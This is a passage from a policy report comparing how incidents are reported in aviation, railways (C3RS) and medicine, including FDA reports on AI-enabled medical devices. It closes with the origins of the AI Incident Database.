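The two systems earn trust in different ways. ASRS keeps the reporter's identity from the regulator and the employer. An action programme involves both, but includes a union to represent employees' interests. Involving the airline means it can retrain a crew or rewrite a procedure itself when it learns of a problem, whereas NASA can only send an alert. But employees have to trust their employer to honour the agreement. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies could copy this arrangement, since their industry has almost no unions.

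NASA receives some reports electronically from the action programmes, so one report can inform both the airline and the wider industry. These transfers also add to NASA's totals, which is another reason not to assume that rising totals mean flying has become more dangerous. Air traffic controllers have their own programme, and those it covers are subject to its terms rather than NASA's waiver. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers.

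With so many programmes, somebody who knows of a problem is more likely to have a suitable place to report it. However, the full record is harder to assemble because each programme has its own rules on who may see what. NASA has also run a version of ASRS for railways, with far fewer companies taking part.

### Wildlife strikes, where someone estimated coverage

The FAA has collected reports of collisions between aircraft and birds since 1965, but nobody analysed them rigorously until the 1990s. The database now also includes collisions with deer, bats and reptiles. Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife scientist who has worked on it since the 1990s, estimated the share of strikes from 2009 to 2013 that were reported to it.

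Dolbeer's estimate that 91% of wildlife strikes were reported, which Wei and Heim quote, applies to commercial transport aircraft at airports with a federal certificate to handle passenger flights. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) gives a figure of 93% for strikes that damaged such aircraft. Across all civil aviation, Dolbeer estimated that only 47% of strikes were reported, up from 42% in 2004–2008.

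AIN's *Wildlife Strike Reports Continue to Increase* (2015) describes the 47% as a share of "known" strikes, while AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* (2015) describes it as a share of strikes that occurred. The difference matters because some strikes, such as a small bird hitting a wing, can go unnoticed and be missing from every list, so the true coverage is lower than a comparison of lists would suggest.

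The gap between 91% and 47% implies very poor reporting elsewhere. Suppose that commercial aircraft at certificated airports had 40 of every 100 strikes. At 91% coverage, about 36 of those would reach the database. For the total to be 47, only 11 of the other 60 would be reported, or about 18%. The true split may be different, but if both estimates are right, the well-reported group had at most about 52% of all strikes.

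Several overlapping channels helped produce the high figure. According to Wei and Heim, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports themselves and added information to another 7% that had also come from someone else. These duplicates did not raise the count, but they made the records more complete. A worker who finds a dead bird on a runway may not know which flight hit it, while a controller may know the flight but not the species.

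Dolbeer concluded that the FAA did not need to make reporting compulsory, because it was already receiving enough reports to follow national trends. However, some reporting was already compulsory. Since January 2012, in the middle of the period he studied, the FAA has required its air traffic staff to report every bird strike they learn of. In 2024, 9% of reports came through that channel.

Wildlife strikes are also unusually easy to report. They often leave a carcass, feathers or a dent, and the person who files the report is seldom to blame. In 2024, airport staff filed 63% of the reports, pilots 18% and air traffic staff 10%. ASRS often relies on people to admit their own mistakes. The FAA has less need to protect anyone's identity in the wildlife database, which users can search by airport and airline.

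Airports benefit more directly from reporting than most contributors to an incident database do. The Smithsonian Institution identifies the remains of struck birds, and handled 6,742 cases involving civil aircraft in 2024. Airport managers can use the results to decide which birds to drive away and which habitats to change. The database can also email an airport, airline or manufacturer as soon as a relevant report arrives.

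Reports rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 22,372 in 2024. Much of the rise probably reflects better reporting. At certificated airports, reported strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings rose from 12.7 in 2000 to 41.3 in 2024, while strikes that caused damage barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. The average weight of the birds reported also fell by 64%, which suggests staff now record many small birds they would once have ignored.

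Another possible explanation is that airports have succeeded in driving away geese and other large birds, which would reduce both the average weight of the birds struck and the share of strikes that cause damage. The FAA credits airports' efforts with holding damage steady while the populations of many large species grew. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the figures alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

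Reports can be incomplete even when the reporting rate is high. Of the 20,898 reports of damage filed between 1990 and 2024, only a quarter included an estimate of repair costs. Some people filed before mechanics had finished assessing the damage. The FAA has to extrapolate from the reports with estimates to calculate what strikes cost the industry, and it warns that its 2024 figure, $473 million, may be too high.

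Coverage is also weakest where small aircraft are most at risk. Wildlife strikes destroyed 88 civil aircraft between 1990 and 2024, 58% of them at general aviation airports, which mainly serve private and business flights. Many of these airports are in rural areas and lack adequate fences to keep out deer. The FAA says reporting is lower there than at certificated airports, and it still asks pilots who use them to report more strikes.

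## Railways: the aviation model with few companies taking part

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates American railway safety, modelled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) on aviation's ASRS and pays NASA to process the reports. Railway workers can use C3RS only if their employer has joined, whereas pilots can report to NASA without their airline's agreement. Railway officials use "close call" for near misses and also for unsafe conditions, which are hazards rather than incidents.

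The idea dates from 2002, when FRA researchers noticed that accidents caused by human error had hardly declined in a decade. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agency's accident database recorded what had happened but not why. Workers and managers both had reasons to keep quiet. Railways traditionally enforced safety rules through discipline. Under a federal law of 1908, an injured railway worker can get compensation only by proving that the employer was negligent, and the amount depends on each side's share of the blame. Openly discussing what went wrong could therefore cost either side money.

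The FRA began testing C3RS in 2007. Four railways took part in the pilot: Amtrak, New Jersey Transit and two freight companies, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific. The freight companies tried it only around North Platte, Nebraska, and Chicago. The full programme started in 2014.

### How a railway joins and what it does with reports

Before anyone can report, the railway's managers, its unions and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sign an agreement that lists the eligible workers and events. Terms vary, but a worker usually has three working days to file, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office. The railway also needs an exemption from FRA rules that require it to revoke the certificates of engineers and conductors who commit certain violations.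 The FRA granted this exemption through waivers for years, then made the waivers permanent in an April 2026 rule, *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors*.

If NASA accepts the report and the worker has met the agreement's other conditions, the employer cannot discipline the worker for the event, and the FRA will not penalise the worker or the employer. Injuries, sabotage, drug and alcohol cases, and accidents serious enough for compulsory reporting do not qualify. Workers can get protection for some events that managers already know about, such as driving a train through a misaligned switch, if they also tell management promptly. Much of the argument over discipline is about these "known events".

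NASA removes identifying details, as it does for pilots, but also holds each report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily work out who sent it. It then passes the report to a peer review team at the railway, usually made up of managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector. The team looks for causes and recommends corrections, and senior managers decide whether to carry them out. One commuter railway added platform markers so that trains of different lengths would stop with every door at the platform.

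ASRS has no equivalent teams inside airlines. The railway teams can recommend an expensive repair but may lack the money or authority to make it. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) classified 232 corrective actions and found that 43.5% were administrative, such as new procedures or training, and only 15.5% were engineering changes.

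### The company's decision and the worker's

In August 2022, 23 of the nearly 800 American railways belonged to C3RS. Nine carried passengers and the other 14 were small or regional freight lines. None of the seven largest freight railways, known as Class I railways, took part. The members' agreements covered about 27,000 workers, or 23% of those who could have been eligible.

Company enrolment therefore limits coverage, however willing workers are to report. If close calls were spread evenly across the eligible workforce and workers at member railways reported half of theirs, C3RS would receive 11.5% of all close calls. Persuading those workers to report every close call would raise coverage only to 23%, while enrolling every other railway, with workers still reporting half, would raise it to 50%.

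Railways that join may still receive few reports. One passenger railway told GAO it had received five since joining in 2019, and a small freight railway had received one. The passenger railway partly blamed poor communication with the contractor that supplied its staff. The freight railway thought it had fewer close calls. Neither could be sure, because nobody knew how many close calls had occurred.

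Some workers report but disclose very little. One review team received a report that read only "I was speeding." In 2022 NASA said that 73% of reports over the previous year had needed a follow-up call and that about 60% of those calls succeeded. Some workers don't answer because they don't recognise the number, and others worry about confidentiality. At a very small railway, managers may be able to identify a reporter from the job and time of day alone. The FRA has tried to reduce this problem by paying the Short Line Safety Institute, a non-profit, to review reports for several small railways.

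### Why railways left or stayed out

Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific both left C3RS after the pilot. One large freight railway that had taken part told GAO that the program duplicated its internal reporting system and did not fit well with it. A former participant also said close calls did not seem to be falling. Two small freight railways, Northern Plains and Port Terminal, were withdrawing in September 2022 after changes in management.

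GAO interviewed 14 railways that had not joined, including all seven Class I railways, the largest. Ten, including all seven, said they already had similar internal systems. Six objected to the limits on discipline, five said NASA's reports would arrive too late, and five doubted that the system was truly confidential. One worried that the FRA inspector on its review team might use the team's discussions in later inspections. GAO did not choose the 14 at random, so the proportions may not hold for small railways.

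The large railways reasonably argue that internal reporting is faster. If a worker reports a faulty signal internally, a manager can send someone to repair it that day, and colleagues can see that reporting works. NASA typically warns a railway about urgent dangers within five days, but ordinary reports can take up to 90 days. The FRA replies that lessons from an internal system don't reach other companies. An internal system may also miss mistakes that workers are afraid to admit to their employer. Seven of the eight members GAO interviewed said C3RS had alerted them to safety problems they would otherwise have missed.

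Non-members can learn from C3RS without contributing to it, because NASA opened its database of de-identified reports to the public in 2021. GAO recommended publicising trends and success stories more widely, partly to persuade more railways to join. That would spread the lessons, but it would also give non-members more of the benefits without joining.

### What happened to safety and discipline

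Ranney and colleagues followed the four pilot sites for five years each, using interviews, surveys of safety culture, and company records. Derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three sites, although at least one of the decreases was not statistically significant. Injuries fell at one site, and workers' views of safety culture improved at all four. Two of the four railways later left, including at least one where derailments had fallen.

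These figures are encouraging but don't show how much C3RS contributed. The railways had volunteered, and the evaluators chose measures separately for each site, which made it easier to find an improvement somewhere. According to GAO, accidents caused by human error also fell by 37% across the industry between 2007 and 2009, when C3RS operated at only a few sites. Some of that decline probably came from railways running fewer trains during the recession.

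Reilly (2017), in a presentation for the FRA, reported that disciplinary hearings fell by 39% at two pilot sites and put the savings at $890,000. Fewer hearings benefit the railway and its workers, but they are weak evidence of safer conduct. C3RS prevents discipline for qualifying events, so hearings could fall even if workers made as many mistakes as before.

The later evaluation is less favourable. Multer and colleagues found that members sometimes had lower accident rates than non-members, but not consistently, and they could not rule out other causes. Most of the railways they studied did not formally track whether their corrections worked. Railways therefore still have little evidence that C3RS will reduce their accidents. Reports fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020, during the pandemic, and by May 2024 had not returned to their 2018 peak, even though more railways had joined.

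### The dispute over discipline

Railway managers worry that workers will use a report to escape punishment for a mistake the company already knows about, and some call the reporting system a "get out of jail free card". They particularly object to protecting people who repeatedly break the same rules. Unions answer that workers will not describe their mistakes if they might lose their jobs for it. BLET, the union that represents locomotive engineers, accuses the large freight railways of harshly disciplining workers who report violations and injuries.

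At one member railway, only 8% to 10% of reports concerned known events with discipline pending. Even if workers filed all of these to avoid punishment, at least 90% of reports had another purpose. Yet the review team spent most of its meetings deciding whether the known events qualified for protection, which left less time to look for causes.

Disputes of this kind also hurt workers. Some have filed a report believing it protected them, but the review team ruled the event ineligible and the railway disciplined them. Multer and colleagues found that such cases damage trust and lead others to report less or leave out details. New technology can make the problem worse. Positive train control, an automatic system that helps prevent speeding and collisions, has turned some speeding that only the crew would have known about into known events. Workers need more protection as a result, but managers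 have less need of their reports to discover the speeding.

The five-year restriction on the FAA's waiver is a precedent for a compromise. C3RS normally sets no limit on reports of known events. Adding one would let railways discipline some repeat offenders while still protecting workers who report mistakes that nobody else knows about.

### After East Palestine

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The next month all seven Class I railways promised to join C3RS, as Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg and the rail unions had urged. FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting* quotes a union leader welcoming the decision as an important step.

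Norfolk Southern was the first to sign an agreement, after months of meetings led by the Federal Railroad Administration. The U.S. Department of Transportation called on the other railroads to keep their promise. *Freight Railroads Don’t Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds* summarises a later investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, which found that only Norfolk Southern and BNSF had begun limited trials and that a federal working group set up to encourage participation had disbanded.

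One Class I trial, probably Norfolk Southern's, limits the number of known events that workers can report. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial for engineers and conductors at three terminals. The evaluation does not name the railway, but the details match Norfolk Southern's agreements. The company planned to run the trial for 12 months and later extended it to about 18.

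The evaluators found that many workers there did not trust the promise of confidentiality and protection from discipline. The railway had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, and workers may have expected this one to end the same way. Reporting varied between terminals, and many reports lacked detail. Staff had introduced the system between jobs over two days, so anyone who was absent missed the introduction. Each terminal had its own review team, and one team corrected some outdated terminology locally but did not recommend a wider change, though it agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem. The evaluators collected their evidence during the first nine months, so trust may have grown since.

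The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 organisations in August 2026, up from 18 in 2022. Norfolk Southern was the only Class I railway among them. The 2022 total is 23 if six small Pennsylvania railways under one agreement are counted separately. Additions include the Belt Railway of Chicago, which had previously left, and Steamtown, a national historic site. New Orleans Public Belt was on the list in March 2026 but not in August.

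### What differs from aviation

| | Aviation: ASRS | Railways: C3RS |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Eligible workers at member railways |
| Usual deadline for protection | 10 days | 3 working days |
| Whose penalties it limits | The regulator's | The employer's and the regulator's |
| Reports in the public database, September 2022 | About 220,500 | About 17,500 |

ASRS is 31 years older than the railway database and open to far more people, so comparing the two doesn't fairly measure willingness to report. The difference in how penalties are waived probably matters more. The FAA can waive its own fines and suspensions without asking an airline. The FRA can also waive its own penalties, but it relies on the railway's agreement to keep the employer from suspending or dismissing a worker. In 2021, the FRA proposed studying ways for workers to report without a separate agreement at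 each railway. This could remove the enrolment barrier for confidential reports, but it probably wouldn't resolve the dispute over known events.

Aviation Safety Action Programs also need the airline's consent, so the need for company consent doesn't fully explain why few railways take part. Amtrak told GAO that the FRA should offer railways better incentives to join, as the FAA had done for airlines. Multer and colleagues suggest that railways try the airlines' approach, in which the company receives the report directly and can interview the worker. That would deal with the complaint about delay, but workers would have to trust their employer with their names.

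The liability law and the history of harsh discipline may also make railways more reluctant than airlines to take part. But the same law covers Amtrak's workers, and Amtrak has stayed in C3RS since 2010. In 2022 about a quarter of passenger railways took part in the program, compared with about 2% of freight railways. Many passenger railways are public bodies, so political pressure may affect them more than it affects private freight companies.

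## Medicine: compulsory reports from manufacturers, voluntary reports from clinicians

Freight railways could stay out of C3RS because no law required them to join. American makers of drugs and medical devices, by contrast, must tell their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), when they learn of certain kinds of harm. Doctors, nurses and patients can also report to the FDA, mostly voluntarily. Hospitals have a separate voluntary system for learning from harm caused by care, such as a fall or a wrong dose. Congress gave that system's records legal privilege in 2005.

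Most of these systems collect reports of "adverse events". For drugs, the term means harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Hospital inspectors use it for harm that results from care, even if nobody made a mistake. Neither definition includes near misses, so most estimates of coverage in medicine count only harm.

### Who reports to the FDA

A drug company has 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They therefore have to report some near misses, whereas near-miss reporting in aviation and on the railways is largely voluntary. Device manufacturers usually have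 30 days to report, but only five working days if the public needs urgent protection.

Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries involving devices, but can choose whether to report malfunctions. Clinicians and patients can use MedWatch, which Wei and Heim describe as one system with different forms for different reporters.

Manufacturers send the FDA most of its reports. A common estimate of their share is about 90%, but it cannot hold for every product. Until 2026 the FDA divided its reports among seven databases, and the mix of reporters differs between products such as drugs and vaccines. The estimate is most plausible for drugs and devices, because their makers have strict duties to report.

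The sender of a report may not be the person who noticed the harm. In 2018 a woman called DarioHealth, which makes a blood glucose monitor, to say that her husband had died. The company filed the report, so it is a manufacturer report even though the information came from a relative. Manufacturers could send 90% of reports and still rely on patients and clinicians for nearly all the information in them.

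In March 2026 the FDA launched a single replacement for the seven databases, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The old databases received about 6 million reports and cost about $37 million to run each year, according to the FDA. The new one publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter, and the FDA planned to move device reports into it that May. This makes reports easier to find but gives nobody a new reason to file them. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change what companies must report.

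The dashboard may even give some people a reason not to report. Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS*, a law firm's commentary, points out that plaintiffs' experts can use the dashboard too. Clinicians, unlike manufacturers, can lawfully respond by not reporting.

Even a large company with a clear legal duty to report may not report everything. According to PharmTech (2026), the FDA warned Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, about three unreported deaths, including one suicide. The duty to report doesn't depend on proof that the drug was to blame, so the omission is little evidence about the drug's safety.

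A duty on manufacturers also does not capture harm that no clinician or patient mentions to them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with reactions found by other means, such as close patient monitoring. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The studies used different methods and covered different drugs, so the implied coverage of 6% is not an estimate for the FDA's database.

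The FDA can still learn from such a small sample, because a cluster of similar reports can reveal a side effect too rare to appear in trials. The agency publishes a list of possible new safety signals each quarter. As with pilots' reports to NASA, though, the number of reports does not measure how often the problem occurs.

### Legal privilege for hospitals

Faulty products cause only some of the harm in hospitals. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, called for a national system for learning from medical errors. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the Act, hospitals can voluntarily report incidents to patient safety organisations, which are private or public bodies that analyse the reports and advise their members. Health insurers and regulators cannot run these organisations, which receive no federal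 funding for this work.

The privilege covers material that a hospital prepares for and sends to a patient safety organisation, along with the organisation's own analysis. With few exceptions, nobody can obtain this material for a lawsuit or disciplinary case, or through a freedom of information request. The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or discharge papers.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose because two similar vials stood side by side. The patient can still sue, and their lawyer can obtain the chart that records the dose, but not the analysis of what went wrong that the hospital wrote for its patient safety organisation. Unlike the FAA's waiver for pilots, the privilege doesn't cancel any penalty.

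Courts have disagreed about whether documents that serve more than one purpose are privileged. *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes the main cases. An Illinois appeals court protected a pharmacy's incident reports in 2012. Kentucky's supreme court ruled in 2014 that reports written to comply with state law were not privileged, and Florida's reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The US Supreme Court declined to review either ruling. Under federal guidance, information prepared for any purpose other than reporting to a patient safety organisation is not protected, so a hospital may need to write two accounts of the same event.

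### How far hospitals take part

The inspector general surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals for the 2019 report, and 474 replied. It estimated that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, a far higher share than takes part in C3RS. Among those hospitals, 97% found the relationship valuable and 80% said feedback had helped prevent further incidents. These ratings are the hospitals' own opinions, and hospitals that disliked the arrangement had probably left or never joined.

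Of the hospitals that stayed out, 97% said the programme duplicated other safety work. Workload was a factor for 87%, uncertainty about the legal protection for nearly three-quarters, and unfamiliarity with the programme for 61%. The large freight railways also complained about duplication, but hospitals have a stronger case in one respect, because reporting to a patient safety organisation doesn't release them from separate state and federal reporting duties.

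Hospitals can also participate while submitting few reports. Some organisations hold "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong. Attendees learn from each other, but the discussions don't produce records for a database. One organisation said its membership had quadrupled since it began holding safe tables, although members were still hesitant to submit written reports.

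Congress also wanted the local organisations to contribute to a national collection, the Network of Patient Safety Databases. Its public website opened in June 2019, almost 14 years after the Act. Part of the delay came from de-identification. By 2017 some organisations had sent data to the contractor that removes identifying details, but the contractor had released none of it to the network because the process made the data less useful. Small details that could identify a hospital may also be what another hospital needs to understand an incident.

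The network is still small. It received 200,110 event reports in 2022, from only three organisations, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). One organisation told the inspector general that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Neither the agency that oversees the network nor the rest of the health department can see reports that identify a hospital. Despite the promise of confidentiality, some hospitals fear that other parts of the department, which also controls Medicare payments, could see their reports and punish them.

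The organisations gain little by contributing. They bear the cost of converting their records to a standard format, and experts told the inspector general that the organisations mostly get high-level trends in return. The format also fits some events badly. In the 2019 report, one organisation said that as many as 80% of the events it received fell into the category "other", which is too broad for a national count to help with prevention.

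Patients contribute even less. Most of the five organisations that the inspector general interviewed for the 2025 report do not accept reports from patients, partly because it is unclear whether the privilege would cover them. Experts at one patient advocacy group suspect that some hospitals report incidents to a patient safety organisation mainly to hide them from families. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens, and the privilege makes it hard for outsiders to check.

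### England's national system

England began collecting incident reports nationally in 2003 through the National Reporting and Learning System. Staff in the National Health Service (NHS) reported incidents to their own organisation, which passed the records to a central database. The system accepted near misses and events that caused no harm, as well as injuries and deaths. Reporting was largely voluntary at first, but from 2010 NHS organisations had to report deaths and severe harm. The Learn from Patient Safety Events service had replaced the system by 2024.

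By the end of the 2010s England was collecting more than 2 million reports a year, about ten times as many as the American network received in 2022, although England has about a sixth of the United States' population. The NHS provides or pays for most of England's health care, so one national body could connect nearly every hospital to one database. American hospitals choose whether to join an organisation, which then chooses whether to pass reports on, and some reports are lost at each step.

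England's larger total does not show that its nurses and doctors report a larger share of incidents. Central collection keeps hospital reports from being lost on the way to the national database, but it does not capture incidents that staff never enter in the hospital's own system.

### How much harm hospitals miss

The inspector general has measured those first losses twice. Each time, its reviewers identified harm among a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured each event.

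HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined harm among patients discharged in October 2008. All 189 hospitals surveyed had incident reporting systems, but these captured only an estimated 14% of harm events. Of the 40 events in the sample that staff had reported, hospitals investigated 28 and changed their policies after five. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a federal patient safety site, staff had reported none of the "never events", errors so serious that they should never happen.

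The second study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, appeared in 2025 and covered patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals supplied information about 266 of them. The hospitals' systems had missed 49% of those 266 events, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. That leaves 94 events, or 35%, that the hospitals had definitely captured.

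The fall from 86% missed to 49% missed may not reflect an improvement in reporting, although TechTarget reads it that way. The first study counted only incident reports, while the second counted any form of surveillance. Hospitals found 54% of the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. They may have become better at searching for harm without their staff becoming more willing to report it.

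Classen and colleagues (2011) compared methods of detecting adverse events at three American hospitals. In one method, the "trigger tool", reviewers searched patients' records for clues that something had gone wrong, such as an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. A doctor then determined whether the patient had been harmed. Together, the methods found 393 adverse events among 795 patients. The trigger tool found 354 of them, an automated search of billing codes found 35, and voluntary reports found four.

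| Study | Harm examined | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| Hazell and Shakir | Drug reactions, 37 studies | 6% (median), by voluntary reports |
| Classen and colleagues | 393 events at three hospitals | 1%, by voluntary reports |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | Medicare patients, October 2008 | 14%, by incident reporting systems |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | Medicare patients, October 2018 | 35%, by any hospital system; another 16% unclear |

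The inspector general counted unavoidable complications as well as mistakes. It judged only 43% of the harm in the 2018 sample preventable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. A hospital could therefore miss many events on the inspector general's list while recording most of its errors. However, hospitals were no more likely to record serious harm than temporary harm, so we can't assume that they record the worst cases.

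Hospitals often failed to report patient harm events to outside authorities, even when the law required it. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals captured 94 events, of which 15 met federal or state requirements for external reporting. They reported five of those 15 (33%) and voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 (9%). The legal duty may have increased reporting, but the sample is tiny and the events that carried a duty were probably different in kind.

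### Why staff do not report

Fear explains less of this underreporting than one might expect from the debate over legal protection. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators said that staff had not considered 61% of all harm events reportable. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. In the later study, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects. Hospitals did not record another 18% because they did not usually capture such events.

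Hospitals gave these explanations to a government inspector, and an administrator is more likely to say that a nurse misunderstood the rules than that the nurse feared the administrator. Confusion is still plausible, because hospitals define harm differently and federal rules do not specify which events they must track. Confusion may also affect professions differently. Nurses filed most of the reports in the 2012 study, and AHRQ PSNet describes a lack of reporting by doctors as a long-standing problem.

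Legal privilege does little to reduce this kind of confusion. A nurse who thinks a bad reaction is a normal side effect will not report it, however well the law protects the report. Privilege seems to matter more when a hospital decides whether to share what it already knows. In the 2019 survey, 83% of participating hospitals said the protection was very important in their decision to work with a patient safety organisation. One organisation said some hospitals in Florida did not report because of the legal uncertainty there. These are stated reasons, and the survey did not test them by comparing reporting before and after the rulings.

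The evidence on feedback is similar. Hospitals value the detailed advice they get from patient safety organisations, and 59% of hospitals work with one. Few of these organisations contribute to the national network, and they see little value in its broad statistics. This fits the idea that useful feedback encourages participation, but the two levels also differ in cost and trust.

Easier forms should help where effort is the obstacle. In 2019, 47 of 74 patient safety organisations said that converting data to the national format was difficult. The inspector general suggested that the network accept other formats, but the agency in charge, AHRQ, did not agree. In 2025 the inspector general proposed using AI to convert written reports automatically. It also suggested that hospitals could run the same query on their own records and share only the results, not the underlying reports. Neither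 change would clarify for staff what counts as harm. To address that, the inspector general has recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions, but it still lists this recommendation as unimplemented.

### AI-enabled devices in the FDA's database

Some of the devices in the FDA's system now contain AI. A hospital may use one to look for signs of disease in a scan or to identify bacteria in a sample. Their manufacturers have the same reporting duties as the makers of pacemakers and syringes, so compulsory incident reporting already exists for this kind of AI. Researchers have studied the resulting reports in MAUDE, the FDA's device database.

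Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 through 2023 to a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and DarioHealth's glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The researchers also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%, but in their own table the four most-reported product types account for only 82%. The two products may be unusually faulty or widely used, or their makers may be unusually diligent about reporting. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so researchers can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

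*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Only 52 (6%) had any report in MAUDE. The researchers also searched manufacturers' safety notices issued in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching record in either source.

That figure is worrying, but it doesn't measure coverage. A manufacturer can find a flaw through its own tests and recall the device before it harms anyone. The figure could also err in the other direction, because the researchers counted reports whether or not they came before the recall, and some companies may have filed reports only after deciding to act. Matching records by device and company name may also miss some. The FDA lets makers of many devices group certain malfunctions into one summary report.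 In Ren and colleagues' sample, 552 of the 903 devices were eligible, so even an accurate count of reports could understate the number of malfunctions.

Many reports on AI devices lack basic facts, and Babic and colleagues found that they were less complete than reports on devices in general.

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
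| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

An AI model may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. Researchers can't look for that pattern in MAUDE because it doesn't provide locations to compare.

The categories can also mislead. Companies classify each report as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Both deaths in the sample involved users of DarioHealth's monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. A heart test that used HeartFlow's software wrongly came back negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Some of the malfunctions in the database were also users' errors, such as a test with an expired glucose strip. Yet two reports about a remote monitoring system that failed to send emergency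 alerts, which could have been fatal for another patient, were classified only as malfunctions.

The relevant reports are hard to find because the standard naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI, so researchers have to screen records by hand, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. The form also gives people no good way to say whether the AI component, the surrounding equipment or the user went wrong. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were associated with about three times the rate of recall, though the estimate is very uncertain.

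Some AI failures are invisible in any single case, so better-completed forms would not reveal them. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease. If only 30 of them have it, the device is badly wrong. But no individual patient has grounds for a report, because a healthy patient could be among the 20% the prediction allowed for. Only someone who compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes can see the failure.

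The same is true of a model that becomes less accurate as the patients or their illnesses change, or one that makes more errors for one ethnic group than for another. The form records what happened to a single patient, but the evidence for these problems comes from comparing groups of patients. By contrast, one witness can describe a misread instruction in aviation or a seeping dam.

Doctors may also ignore a poor AI tool. If software that ranks emergency patients gives unhelpful advice, busy staff can go back to their own judgement. No patient is harmed and nobody files a report, so the manufacturer may never find out that the product doesn't work.

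Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. They also want manufacturers to test whether similar patients get similar results and to assess performance across different groups. Manufacturers would then have to look for failures instead of waiting for complaints. But they would also decide which changes are significant, and they can report a shift in the patient population only if they notice it. Instead of these measures, or in addition to them, Babic and colleagues suggest labels that describe the people on whom a manufacturer trained and tested its device. A hospital whose patients differ from that group would at least know to check the results itself.

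## AI incident collections built from news reports

The law requires American medical device makers to report failures to the FDA. No such law covered most other uses of AI when researchers began collecting AI incidents in the late 2010s, so they turned to news reports. The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. All three still depend on journalists for information about incidents.

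### How the AI Incident Database began

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls that companies were repeating each other's mistakes because AI, unlike aviation, had no shared record of failures. A few people kept their own lists, but McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, complained that readers had to page through them to find a relevant case. He wanted an archive that companies could search before launching a product. A company planning a translation feature, for example, would find that a social network's software had once translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest.

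The Partnership on AI hosted the project. Technology companies fund the partnership, but non-profit groups share control of its board. Incidents in the database at first had numbers but no titles, partly because McGregor expected companies and non-profits to disagree about the wording.

Sam Yoon, a research assistant, assembled most of the AI Incident Database's early records. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, Yoon started from links that two other people had collected, searched Google for similar events and opened promising results on the first three pages. The database's managers warn in the same document that the collection represents "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. The database opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 articles and other documents.

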